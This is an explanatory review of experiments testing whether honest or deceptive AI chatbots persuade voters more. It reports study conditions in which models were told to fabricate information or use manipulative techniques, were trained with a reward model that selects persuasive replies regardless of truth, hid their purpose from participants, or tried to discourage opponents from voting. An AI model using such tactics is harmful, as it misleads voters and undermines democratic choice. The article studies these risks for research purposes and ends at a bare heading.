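# Has AI persuasion research tested honest against deceptive AI in political messaging?

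## What would count as a test of honest against deceptive AI

AI persuasion research measures how far people change their opinions or behaviour after reading AI-written text or talking with an AI. The experiments use large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large collections of writing to produce text. Most people know them as chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Since 2024, university researchers, government institutes and AI companies have run many experiments on subjects including government policy, presidential candidates, conspiracy theories and charitable giving. The research is of interest partly because campaigns would have a reason to use chatbots that lie if they won over more voters than chatbots that keep to the facts.

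Researchers have compared honest and deceptive chatbots by testing them on separate groups of people, but no experiment published by 6 December 2026 appears to have let the same voter hear from both on one political issue.

### How a persuasion experiment runs

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used a design that much of the field shares. UK adults rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with three statements about a randomly assigned political issue and explained their view in a text box. People in the treatment group then talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them of a particular stance. These conversations lasted two to ten turns, with an average of seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the same statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

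The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups at the end. If average support for a policy ends at 60 among people who talked with the chatbot and 51 in the control group, the effect is 9 points. People are assigned to groups at random, so in a large sample the groups start out alike and the conversation is the likely cause of any gap. The control group also accounts for changes unrelated to the argument, since people may answer a little differently when asked the same question twice. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the control participants also chatted with an AI, but about a neutral, non-political topic, to account for any effect of chatting itself. Some experiments have no control group. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) omitted one in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* because earlier work with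 their method had found almost no change in people who discussed something unrelated.

### Honest persuaders and true conclusions

An honest persuader is an AI instructed or trained to argue its side using only claims it has reason to think are true, without creating false impressions. A deceptive persuader is an AI allowed or instructed to make false claims or create misleading impressions to win its case. Both definitions concern how the AI argues, so either persuader's conclusion may be true or false.

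Suppose violent crime fell in a city last year, according to both police records and a survey of victims, but the candidates for mayor dispute whether it did. A claim about the change in crime could be honest and true, honest but false, dishonest but true, or dishonest and false.

| | Conclusion is true: crime fell | Conclusion is false: crime rose |
|---|---|---|
| Honest persuader | Quotes the police total and the victim survey, and gives the margin of error | Relies on an early police release that counted one district twice, and has no reason to doubt it |
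| Deceptive persuader | Invents a university study to convince voters that crime fell | Invents a string of murders |

It is hard to make an AI argue honestly for a false conclusion. If crime fell and a chatbot has the correct figures, it cannot argue in good faith that crime rose. An experimenter would have to give it faulty sources or pick a question on which the model is mistaken. When Costello and colleagues told a chatbot to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate claims, it sometimes argued against the theories instead. It is easier to find an AI lying for a true conclusion. In another of their experiments, a chatbot that was allowed to lie argued against conspiracy theories, nearly all of them false, and about 12 percent of the claims the researchers checked from those arguments were false.

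Several well-known experiments vary honesty and truth together. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave participants questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and had a chatbot argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) also classifies persuasion as truthful or deceptive by whether the persuader steered people towards a correct or an incorrect answer. These designs measure the truth advantage, which is the extra persuasive effect, if any, of arguing for a true conclusion over a false one. But a chatbot that knows the right answer and defends the wrong one is also deceiving, so these designs cannot separate the effect of dishonesty from the effect of having a weaker case.

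Merging honesty with accuracy can also produce mislabelling. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) labelled an AI's explanation honest if it agreed with the recorded truth of a headline or trivia item and deceptive if it disagreed. One of its published examples is the statement that the black box in a plane is black, which it recorded as true. It labelled as deceptive an explanation that the box is bright orange, although flight recorders are bright orange.

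Costello and colleagues point out that a true claim usually has more and better evidence behind it, and that people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, which would give honest AI an advantage. But *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of the field, points out that the facts limit what an accurate argument can contain, while a misleading argument can take whatever form suits the persuader. The outcome depends heavily on whether listeners can spot a false claim during a conversation, when they have little chance to look anything up.

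Most political persuasion concerns opinions that are neither true nor false. Whether the government should raise the minimum wage depends on how a person weighs the pay of low earners against prices, profits and jobs, and no measurement can settle how to weigh them. But arguments about the minimum wage also include factual claims, for example about whether employment fell after the last increase, and a chatbot can get these right, get them wrong or make them up. Hackenburg and colleagues accordingly checked the individual claims their chatbots made and did not try to grade the 707 political positions the chatbots defended. Either side of a policy issue can be argued honestly or deceptively, so an experiment can test whether honesty helps or hurts a persuader, but it cannot test whether the true side has an advantage, because neither side is true or false.

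### Lying, paltering and honest error

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to mislead. Paltering is misleading someone with true statements. For example, a chatbot defending a tax cut palters if it tells voters that the average household gained £400 but leaves out that a few rich households received nearly all the money. An honest error is a false claim that the speaker had reason to believe.

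*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) counts both lying and paltering as deception. Its definition requires a deliberate attempt to hide or fabricate facts to create or maintain "a belief that the LLM itself considers false", which excludes honest errors. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes a study of election chatbots in which the researchers gave the models on both sides the same instruction to stay factual. The models still made false statements, and those arguing for right-wing candidates made more. A typical error was crediting economic figures to the wrong administration. Nobody had told the models to deceive, so the result is a difference in accuracy and does not show that one side's chatbots were lying.

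Fact-checking alone cannot sort these cases, because a lie and an honest error receive the same low score, while paltering receives a high one. Researchers who ran two large studies of political chatbots acknowledged in a summary on the news site AIhub that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". Costello and colleagues similarly distinguished the local truth of each claim from the global truth of the conclusion the claims support, and found that the two may be only weakly connected.

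Experimenters cannot easily inspect a model's beliefs, but they do control its instructions. The practical way to vary honesty is therefore to tell one chatbot to be truthful and another that it may deceive, then check what each one did. The check is necessary because a chatbot that is allowed to deceive may refuse to lie, and one told to be truthful may still get its facts wrong or leave a false impression.

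### Separate groups and a head-to-head contest

In a separate-groups comparison, some participants hear the honest AI, others hear the deceptive AI, and the researchers compare how far each group's views shift on average. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran one of the few such comparisons that concern politics. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in conversations about public policy, finance or health. One version of the chatbot was told to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false promises. Another version had the same hidden goal of winning the person over, but was told not to invent misinformation or deceive. A third group talked to no AI and instead turned over cards with one-sided arguments.

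On public policy, both chatbots did better than the cards at changing people's beliefs and at getting them to say they would sign a petition. The two chatbots' effects did not differ significantly, although 30.3 percent of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate contained a manipulative technique, against 8.8 percent for the other. This is useful evidence that telling an AI to manipulate does not necessarily make it more persuasive about politics. It is weaker evidence about lying, because an appeal to fear need not contain any falsehood, and the researchers did not report how accurate the chatbots' claims were. Even the chatbot without orders to manipulate kept its purpose from the person it was talking to, so it was not fully honest.

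Hackenburg and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of lying itself. They told one model to use fabricated information and compared it with the same model given an ordinary instruction to argue with facts and evidence. The instruction to fabricate did not make the model significantly more persuasive, but it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the two groups received fairly similar material.

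In a head-to-head contest, an honest AI and a deceptive AI address the same question for the same participant. Researchers sometimes use the term more loosely. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, use it for a statistical comparison between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had talked to different people. Exposing each participant to both kinds of AI is not enough if the questions differ. Danry and colleagues showed each participant a mixture of honest and deceptive explanations, but every explanation concerned a different statement, so nobody had to decide which of two opposed accounts to believe.

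An honest and a deceptive chatbot that are equally persuasive in separate groups may not be equally persuasive to a voter who hears both. Suppose the honest one raises support for a carbon tax by 10 points in one group, and the deceptive one lowers it by 10 points in another. The two effects would cancel out if each argument worked just as well in the presence of the other, but there are good reasons to doubt that. The honest chatbot may point out that a striking figure is invented, after which the voter discounts everything else the deceptive one says. But the deceptive chatbot can make the same accusation falsely, and a voter who cannot check may then distrust both, or side with whichever sounded more certain. The deceptive chatbot can also make false claims faster than the honest one can answer them.

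Experiments on factual questions show that people can judge claims differently when a second AI argues the other side. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people judge claims about COVID-19. The share of correct judgments rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent when two AIs argued opposite answers, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent when a single AI argued for one answer, which was correct half the time. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also found a gain with two AIs and none with one, on scientific and technological topics. Both studies assigned the AIs a side and did not vary their honesty, so the results cannot predict whether a dishonest AI would lose to an honest one. They do show that it is unsafe to infer the result of a contest between two AIs from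 experiments with only one.

Average shifts in belief can also hide differences that matter in an election, where the result depends on how many people change sides. Costello and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for a conspiracy theory and one arguing against it shifted belief by similar amounts on average, but the one arguing against it produced more than twice as many shifts of 40 points or more. A few large shifts can change a different number of votes than many small ones. The researchers did not test the chatbots in competition, but they suggest that debunking may have an advantage there, because the chatbots arguing against a conspiracy theory changed what participants said they would post on social media much more than the chatbots arguing for it did.

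### Five criteria for a direct test

1. **Political content.** The participants should be forming a view of a policy, a party or a candidate. Results from other subjects may not carry over: in the DeepMind experiments, orders to manipulate made the chatbot more effective on some measures in finance and health, but on none in public policy.

2. **Deliberate variation of honesty.** The researchers should set the honesty of each AI themselves, keep the model and the issue the same, and confirm that the AI followed its instructions. It is not enough to observe that the more persuasive chatbots made more false claims, since they may also have made more claims of every kind.

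3. **Both sides heard by the same person.** Each participant should hear the honest and the deceptive AI on the same question, whether in turn or in a debate.

4. **Claims fact-checked.** Someone should check what both AIs said, and should look for misleading omissions as well as false statements. Otherwise a finding that deception made no difference could simply mean that there was very little of it.

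5. **Outcomes measured later or outside the survey.** A rating taken minutes after a conversation may not last. One month on, Hackenburg and colleagues could still detect between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect. Petitions and donations ask more of people than moving a slider does, but they do not reproduce ordinary life, where, as Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues, getting hold of someone's attention is harder than persuading them. In the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot with covert instructions to argue against its users' views on universal basic income had few natural openings to do so, while a single openly persuasive conversation in a survey had a strong effect.

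## Policy opinions: number of claims and their accuracy in the UK experiments

Two sets of large experiments in the UK measured how far chatbots moved people's opinions on government policy and how accurate the chatbots' claims were. Chatbots that made more factual claims were generally more persuasive. But in the first set, telling four commercial models to argue with facts and evidence made them less accurate as well as more persuasive. This may be because false claims persuade people better than true ones. Or a model may make more mistakes when it has to produce more facts, without the mistakes making it more persuasive.

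In an earlier experiment, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (April 2024), Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compared arguments that models generated from four different prompts, or written instructions. Participants rated their support for an opinion, read one short argument for it, and rated their support again. The topics were ones on which few people have fixed views, such as the rules for moderating online content. One prompt allowed the model to make up facts, statistics and sources, and its arguments were the most persuasive on average. This advantage may not have come from deception, because the prompts also differed in other ways. A model allowed to invent statistics may use more of them than a model told to reason logically, and readers may respond to the quantity.

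### Eight prompts and a reward model

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 participants in total, some of whom took part more than once. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues. The smallest could run on a laptop, and the largest, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, were among the most advanced at the time.

In each conversation, the chatbot followed one of eight prompts, chosen at random. The table shows how many checkable claims the chatbots made under each prompt in the third experiment, which used four commercial models. It also shows how many points more or less persuasive each prompt was than the basic one.

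| Prompt | Instruction to the model | Claims per conversation | Persuasion compared with the basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and pieces of evidence | 21.8 | +2.8 |
| Mega | Choose freely among all the other strategies | 12.4 | +1.9 |
| Debate | Use rhetorical techniques found in UK parliamentary debates | 12.8 | +1.2 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 4.3 | 0 |
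| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | 12.0 | −0.9 |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the listener's own moral values | 2.1 | −1.8 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before arguing | 2.4 | −3.5 |

The researchers also tried to make the models more persuasive through further training. Their most successful method used a reward model, a second AI that scores possible replies. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from a conversation so far, how much the participant's opinion would change. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. Because the scores reflected only predicted persuasion, the system would select a false reply over a true one whenever the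 false one scored higher.

A simpler method, supervised fine-tuning, trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The researchers applied it only to open models, which anyone can download and modify.

### Claim density and persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to identify every such claim in more than 91,000 conversations and found 466,769.

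Across all three experiments, the information prompt shifted opinion by 10.6 points and the basic prompt by 8.3. When the averages for the eight prompts were compared, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion (95 percent interval 0.23 to 0.38). Claim density accounted for 44 percent of the explainable differences in persuasion across all conditions, and 75 percent among the commercial models.

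Because the researchers assigned the prompts at random, the prompts must have caused the differences in persuasion. It is less certain that the claims did, because a prompt that asks for evidence also changes the conversation's tone, the length of the replies and how much the chatbot asks about the other person's views. The norms prompt is an exception to the general pattern, since it produced almost three times as many claims as the basic prompt but was slightly less persuasive. Many of its claims were presumably about how many other people agreed, which may be a weak reason to change one's mind. In the first set of conversations, the debate prompt was also slightly more persuasive than the information prompt, despite producing about a third fewer claims.

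The count could also have been misleading if GPT-4o found claims more easily in some styles of writing than in others. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using participants' ratings of how much they had learned and found the same relationship.

### When accuracy fell

A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy, and the researchers counted scores above 50 as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers scored 198 of the messages, and their average scores correlated strongly with the AI's (0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation). All 198 came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so how well the AI scored other models' messages is less certain.

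Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate. In the third experiment, the share fell sharply for some models when they followed the information prompt.

| Model | Prompt | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims (percent) | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Information | 10.9 | 84 | 10.4 |
| | All others | 2.9 | 90 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Information | 22.3 | 72 | 15.5 |
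| | All others | 8.3 | 82 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | Information | 27.8 | 62 | 15.4 |
| | All others | 9.4 | 78 | 11.8 |
| Grok-3 | Information | 35.3 | 45 | 11.8 |
| | All others | 13.0 | 73 | 9.0 |

Every model became more persuasive and less accurate under the information prompt, but the pattern is less regular when models are compared with each other. Multiplying claims by accuracy suggests that GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 each made roughly 16 accurate claims per conversation under this prompt. Grok-3 also made about 19 inaccurate claims, compared with about six for GPT-4.5, yet GPT-4.5 was almost four points more persuasive. Grok-3 gained no visible advantage from its extra inaccurate claims, though the two models differ in many other ways.

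The researchers found a similar trade-off between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI does not publish enough about its training to show why both changed. The researchers' own reward model raised the persuasive effect of open models by 2.3 points and lowered their accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. In the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, prompt and training, the average effect was 15.9 points. The chatbots made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation in this group, and 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent in the average condition.

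But some changes raised persuasion without lowering accuracy. The reward model made the commercial models in the third experiment 0.8 points more persuasive, with no detectable loss of accuracy. Larger open models were both more persuasive and more accurate than smaller ones. With each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training, the persuasive effect rose by about 1.8 points and the share of accurate claims by about five percentage points. Only 40 percent of the claims made by the smallest model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, were accurate, and it moved opinion by about one point. Supervised fine-tuning made open models more accurate and left their persuasiveness about the same. A campaign would therefore not always have to give up accuracy to get a more persuasive chatbot, although the information prompt, the cheapest method, did lower accuracy.

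### The instruction to fabricate

The test of fabricated information was part of the second experiment. It used Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, and compared it with the same model under the ordinary information prompt. About 3,600 people took part in the test, roughly half with each version.

| Llama 3.1 405B | Accurate claims | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary information prompt | About 75 percent | Baseline |
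| Told to use fabricated information | About 73 percent | 0.7 points lower |

The 95 percent interval for the difference in persuasion runs from 1.7 points lower to 0.3 points higher, which makes a large benefit from the instruction unlikely. The result is much weaker evidence about the benefit of lying, because the instruction produced so little lying. Chatbots using the information prompt made about nine claims per conversation in this experiment. If Llama did too, the instruction added roughly one false claim for every four conversations.

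Accuracy hardly changed, possibly because the model often ignored the instruction or invented details that happened to be close to the truth. The automatic checker may also have missed some inventions, since a web search cannot easily prove that an obscure study does not exist. For the eight ordinary prompts, the researchers had GPT-4o grade 1,000 conversations and confirmed that the models mostly used their assigned strategy. A similar check of the fabrication prompt would need to look at how the model argued as well as its accuracy score.

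The comparison also lacked a properly honest side, since about a quarter of the claims made under the ordinary prompt were inaccurate.

Even so, the design has an advantage over Anthropic's 2024 test. Both versions of Llama had to argue with information, so the deceptive version was less likely to win simply by offering more evidence. This difference may explain why permission to invent facts seemed to make the AI more persuasive in 2024, while the instruction to fabricate did not do so here. Other explanations are possible, because the experiments also used different models and Anthropic's participants read a single message instead of holding a conversation.

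### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by an overlapping team, tested newer models against ordinary members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions that everyone argued for and had about eight hours of paid preparation. All the AI models used the information prompt.

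The AI shifted opinion by about 14 points in the first two experiments, compared with 4.7 for the ordinary members of the public, 7.2 for the tournament's best performers and 8.3 for the debaters. In a third experiment, the canvassers shifted it by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than the AI. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they made 54 percent more claims, but their persuasive effect did not rise by a statistically detectable amount.

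Next the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' speed and message length. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI normally replied in less than a second with an average of 294. With these limits, the AI's claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from 1.7 points lower to 1.6 higher.

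This shows that the AI's advantage depended on how much it could write and how fast, but it does not isolate the effect of the number of claims, because the limits changed speed, length and claims together. Participants also rated the slowed AI as more like a human. Their ratings fell most for how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned, which fits the idea that the main loss was information. The claim counts fit that idea less well. The slowed AI made about 12 claims per conversation but was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, who probably made fewer than five, since their 54 percent increase amounted to about 1.6 claims.

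Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally) could account for 89 percent of the differences in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). When the researchers counted only accurate claims, R² fell to 0.75. If inaccurate claims had no effect, leaving them out should have improved the fit, or at least not made it worse, so the drop suggests that inaccurate claims had some persuasive effect too. With only 13 groups, though, one or two unusual models could strongly influence both figures.

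Participants were also poor at noticing inaccuracy. After each conversation they rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and these ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with a feeling of having learned a lot. People may have struggled because the AI's replies were long, arrived almost at once, and were not disputed by anyone else. But the researchers had not told any of the persuaders to lie, so the result mostly concerns people's ability to spot errors. A chatbot that invented dramatic events might arouse more suspicion.

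The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of those from the policy experiments answered, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation months before polling day would probably make little difference to most voters, and people may rarely have such conversations with a chatbot outside paid surveys. The follow-up compared AI with humans, so it does not show whether opinions based on false claims fade faster, for instance because people later come across the correct figures.

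A fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser who had raised money professionally. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was still detectable.

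### Seven models in the United States

Two American experiments from August and November 2025 suggest that asking for facts does not always help. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 19,145 people. The issues were whether to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents.

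In the first of the two experiments, the chatbots raised the share of people supporting lower tuition fees by 20 percentage points on average, while a campaign-style video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. Across both experiments, Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok 4 was the least. The percentage-point figures reflect how many people moved into or out of support, so they are not comparable with the UK results, which measure average movement along a scale.

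Chen and colleagues reused the information prompt from the UK experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues had found it the most effective of the eight prompts, and research on election chatbots had also found that facts helped persuade people. In the first American experiment, the information prompt made no clear difference overall. For Claude Sonnet 4, the effect was 19.2 percentage points with the information prompt and 18.5 with a plain request to persuade; for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the figures were 12.7 and 17.1.

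This complicates the simple rule that more facts mean more persuasion. Newer models may already use plenty of evidence when asked to be persuasive, so the information prompt would add little. That would not explain why GPT-4.1 did worse with the prompt, which may have made its replies tedious or hard to follow. The ranking also measures only persuasion, so we cannot tell from it whether Claude was ahead because its claims were more accurate, more numerous or better chosen.

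### Whether false claims add anything

A chatbot that makes 20 true claims and ten false ones may well persuade more people than one that makes only ten claims, all true, but the extra true claims could account for the whole difference. To find out whether the false claims helped, researchers need to compare chatbots that make the same number of claims but differ in accuracy.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to separate the effect of claims' accuracy from the effect of their number statistically. They took the average change of opinion for every combination of model, prompt and training, and estimated how it varied with the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones. If false claims were especially persuasive, then among combinations with the same total, those with more false claims should have moved opinion further. The researchers did not find this in any of the three experiments.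 In the third, each extra accurate claim was associated with about 0.31 more points of persuasion, and each extra inaccurate claim with almost none. In the second, the difference between accurate and inaccurate claims was too small to be sure of.

These estimates are limited because the researchers did not assign false claims at random. The conditions with the most false claims often involved particular models, such as Grok-3 or the smallest open ones, which may have been unconvincing for other reasons. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Neither set of experiments suggests that a false claim persuades more than a true one, but they differ on whether it persuades about as much or much less. The difference matters for deceptive campaigns because, if invented facts work as well as real ones, a chatbot can make up for a shortage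 of evidence by inventing it.

David Rand, a senior author on the 2025 study, suspects that a model pushed to supply more and more facts runs out of good ones and starts to make things up. The accuracy of all four models fell under the information prompt, which fits this explanation. But the number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made fewer claims per conversation than the August 2024 version (about nine versus about 11), yet it was less accurate (78 percent versus 84 percent). Something else about the newer version, perhaps its training, made it less accurate.

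The other view, which draws on the point already quoted from *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, is that being free to make false claims is itself an advantage. Suppose a voter opposes a new hospital policy because of waiting times. An honest chatbot may have only a small, inconclusive trial to cite, while a deceptive one can invent a large trial in the voter's own county in which the policy halved waiting times.

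Lies made to order in this way could be much more persuasive than the average false claim in the UK data, where most false claims came from chatbots that nobody had told to deceive. The statistical comparisons therefore test Rand's explanation better than they test this one. The Llama experiment included an instruction to fabricate, but it produced too few extra falsehoods to show which explanation is right. The two explanations also lead to different predictions. If deception helps only by supplying more claims, an honest chatbot should be as persuasive as a deceptive one on subjects with plenty of good evidence, such as the effects of smoking bans, and less persuasive where evidence is scarce. If deception helps by letting the chatbot choose the ideal claim, the deceptive chatbot should be more persuasive on both kinds of subject.

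### One persuader for each issue

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* opens by describing elections, lobbying and fundraising as contests of persuasion, in which rivals compete for the same audience. In its experiments, each participant talked with only one persuader about a given issue, and the researchers compared the persuaders' scores afterwards. Anyone who returned for another session of the same experiment discussed a different issue. All the persuaders on an issue argued for the same position, so participants never had to choose between an AI and a human who disagreed. Participants in the 2025 experiments also talked with one chatbot and heard one side of the issue at a time.

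Participants failed to notice inaccurate claims when nobody challenged them, and they might notice more if an honest opponent joined the conversation. But if a chatbot made 37 claims and a third were false, the opponent would have to correct about 12, and the voter would have to read all the corrections.

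## Candidates: chatbots for opposing sides in three national elections

*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) mainly studied preferences between candidates rather than opinions on policy, using chatbots that argued for each side. The experiments took place during the 2024 US presidential campaign and the 2025 Canadian and Polish campaigns, with a smaller one on a Massachusetts ballot measure. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate were less accurate than those arguing for his opponent. The researchers had not planned this difference, so it is limited evidence on whether false claims win votes.

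### Instructions to the chatbots

The US experiment ran in late August and early September 2024 with 2,306 participants. They rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris, the Democrat) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump, the Republican). They also chose the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them and wrote about how the candidates compared on it. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a three-round conversation with a chatbot that favoured either Harris or Trump. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-4o and could search the web through a model from the AI search company Perplexity.

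The chatbot's first goal was to move the person towards its candidate. Its second goal was to encourage its own candidate's supporters to vote and discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting, for example by arguing that one vote would make no difference. Its prompt included an instruction to be "subtle, positive, respectful, and fact-based".

An instruction to be fact-based is weaker than an instruction to be truthful, because a chatbot could follow the first while getting some facts wrong or choosing true facts that mislead. The peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* shows that the researchers first described the models as instructed to be accurate, then changed the wording to "fact-based" because it was more precise. The control chatbot in Massachusetts, which argued that cats are better than dogs, was the only one in the project explicitly instructed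 not to make false statements.

The researchers also hid the chatbots' purpose, so neither side's chatbot was a fully honest persuader. Nature Asia (2025) reported that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, but according to the paper's supplement, the researchers told them beforehand that the AI was neutral and explained its real instructions only afterwards.

In Canada and Poland, the researchers dropped the attempts to discourage voting, and all participants discussed a policy issue. The researchers also varied the model at random, using versions of GPT and DeepSeek in both countries, plus versions of Llama in Canada.

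### Shifts in candidate preference

The table shows how far apart the two groups were on the 100-point scale after the conversations. The Canadian and Polish figures are for the ordinary, fact-based prompt.

| Election | Participants in the whole experiment | Candidates | Difference between the groups (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | 2,306 | Kamala Harris and Donald Trump | 2.9 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | Mark Carney (Liberal) and Pierre Poilievre (Conservative) | 10.0 |
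| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | Rafał Trzaskowski (liberal) and Karol Nawrocki (conservative) | 9.9 |

The two chatbots argued for opposing sides, so each accounts for only part of the difference. In Canada and Poland, each moved people about five points from their starting positions. That figure is the fairer one to compare with the UK results, which measure one chatbot's effect against a control group.

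Most of the movement came from people who had preferred the candidate the chatbot argued against, partly because strong supporters of the chatbot's candidate had little room left to move on the scale. Press accounts disagree about which American group moved by about four points. The regression in the supplement suggests that it was Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot. Among people one standard deviation to Trump's side of the average, the two chatbots' groups ended about 3.7 points apart, compared with 2.1 points among people equally far to Harris's side. The difference was also larger when the conversation was about policy (about 3.8 points) than when it was about a candidate's character (1.9 points).

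The US chatbots also raised the stated likelihood of voting among their own candidate's supporters by two to three points on a 100-point scale. Their attempts to discourage the opposing candidate's supporters from voting had no significant effect.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the shifts were smaller in the US partly because Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. They also suggest that the US chatbots gave a candidate's opponents a mixed message by praising the candidate while arguing that voting was pointless.

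The Massachusetts results fit the idea that people are easier to persuade on less familiar subjects. In the week before the November 2024 election, 501 people discussed a proposal to legalise and regulate psychedelic drugs. Strong opponents who talked with a chatbot that favoured the proposal ended 14.8 points more supportive than a control group of strong opponents who discussed cats and dogs. Strong supporters who talked with a chatbot that opposed it ended 5.6 points less supportive than their own control group. Among people without strong views, those who talked with the favourable chatbot ended 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked with the opposing one.

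### What remained after a month

The researchers contacted the US participants again an average of 41 days later, still before the election, and 1,936 responded. On average, about 34 percent of the immediate change in candidate preference remained. If everyone who didn't respond had returned to their original view, the figure would be 25 percent.

These estimates track changes in each person's answers, whatever caused them. In a stricter test that compared the two groups directly, 26 percent of the original difference remained, which was less than one point and too small to distinguish from zero. This does not show that the effect had gone, because the researchers' simulations show that the direct comparison often misses effects that have partly faded. They reported no follow-up for Canada or Poland, where the immediate shifts were larger.

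### Chatbots that could not use facts

In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some of the chatbots not to use facts or evidence. The table shows how far each chatbot moved people from their starting point towards its candidate.

| Chatbot arguing for | Ordinary prompt (points) | No facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Carney | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Poilievre | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Trzaskowski | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| Nawrocki | 5.2 | 0.4 |

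The difference between the opposing groups fell by 59 percent in Canada and 78 percent in Poland. Without facts, the pro-Nawrocki chatbot even moved Nawrocki's supporters 3.3 points towards his opponent.

Besides removing facts, the prompt banned "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking" and any other persuasion based on reasons. One of the resulting messages compared Carney to a ship's captain in turbulent waters and then to a skilled gardener, without mentioning anything he had done. A reviewer called the prompt "extremely lobotomizing". The researchers replied that the chatbots still produced meaningful arguments, which relied on stories, rapport and enthusiasm, and they added examples to the supplement. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot persuades better when it can give reasons and evidence, but it cannot show how much of the loss in persuasiveness came from the missing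 facts alone.

It also doesn't show that the facts have to be true. The ordinary prompt allowed both accurate and inaccurate claims, and the no-facts prompt removed both, so invented statistics might have worked as well as real ones.

The experiment in Poland tested two further prompts. One stopped the chatbot from tailoring its arguments to the person, which did not significantly change persuasion. The other removed all the advice on how to persuade, including the instruction to be fact-based. Persuasion again did not change significantly, and accuracy fell by only about one point out of 100, so the models apparently relied on facts even without being told to.

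### How the messages were scored

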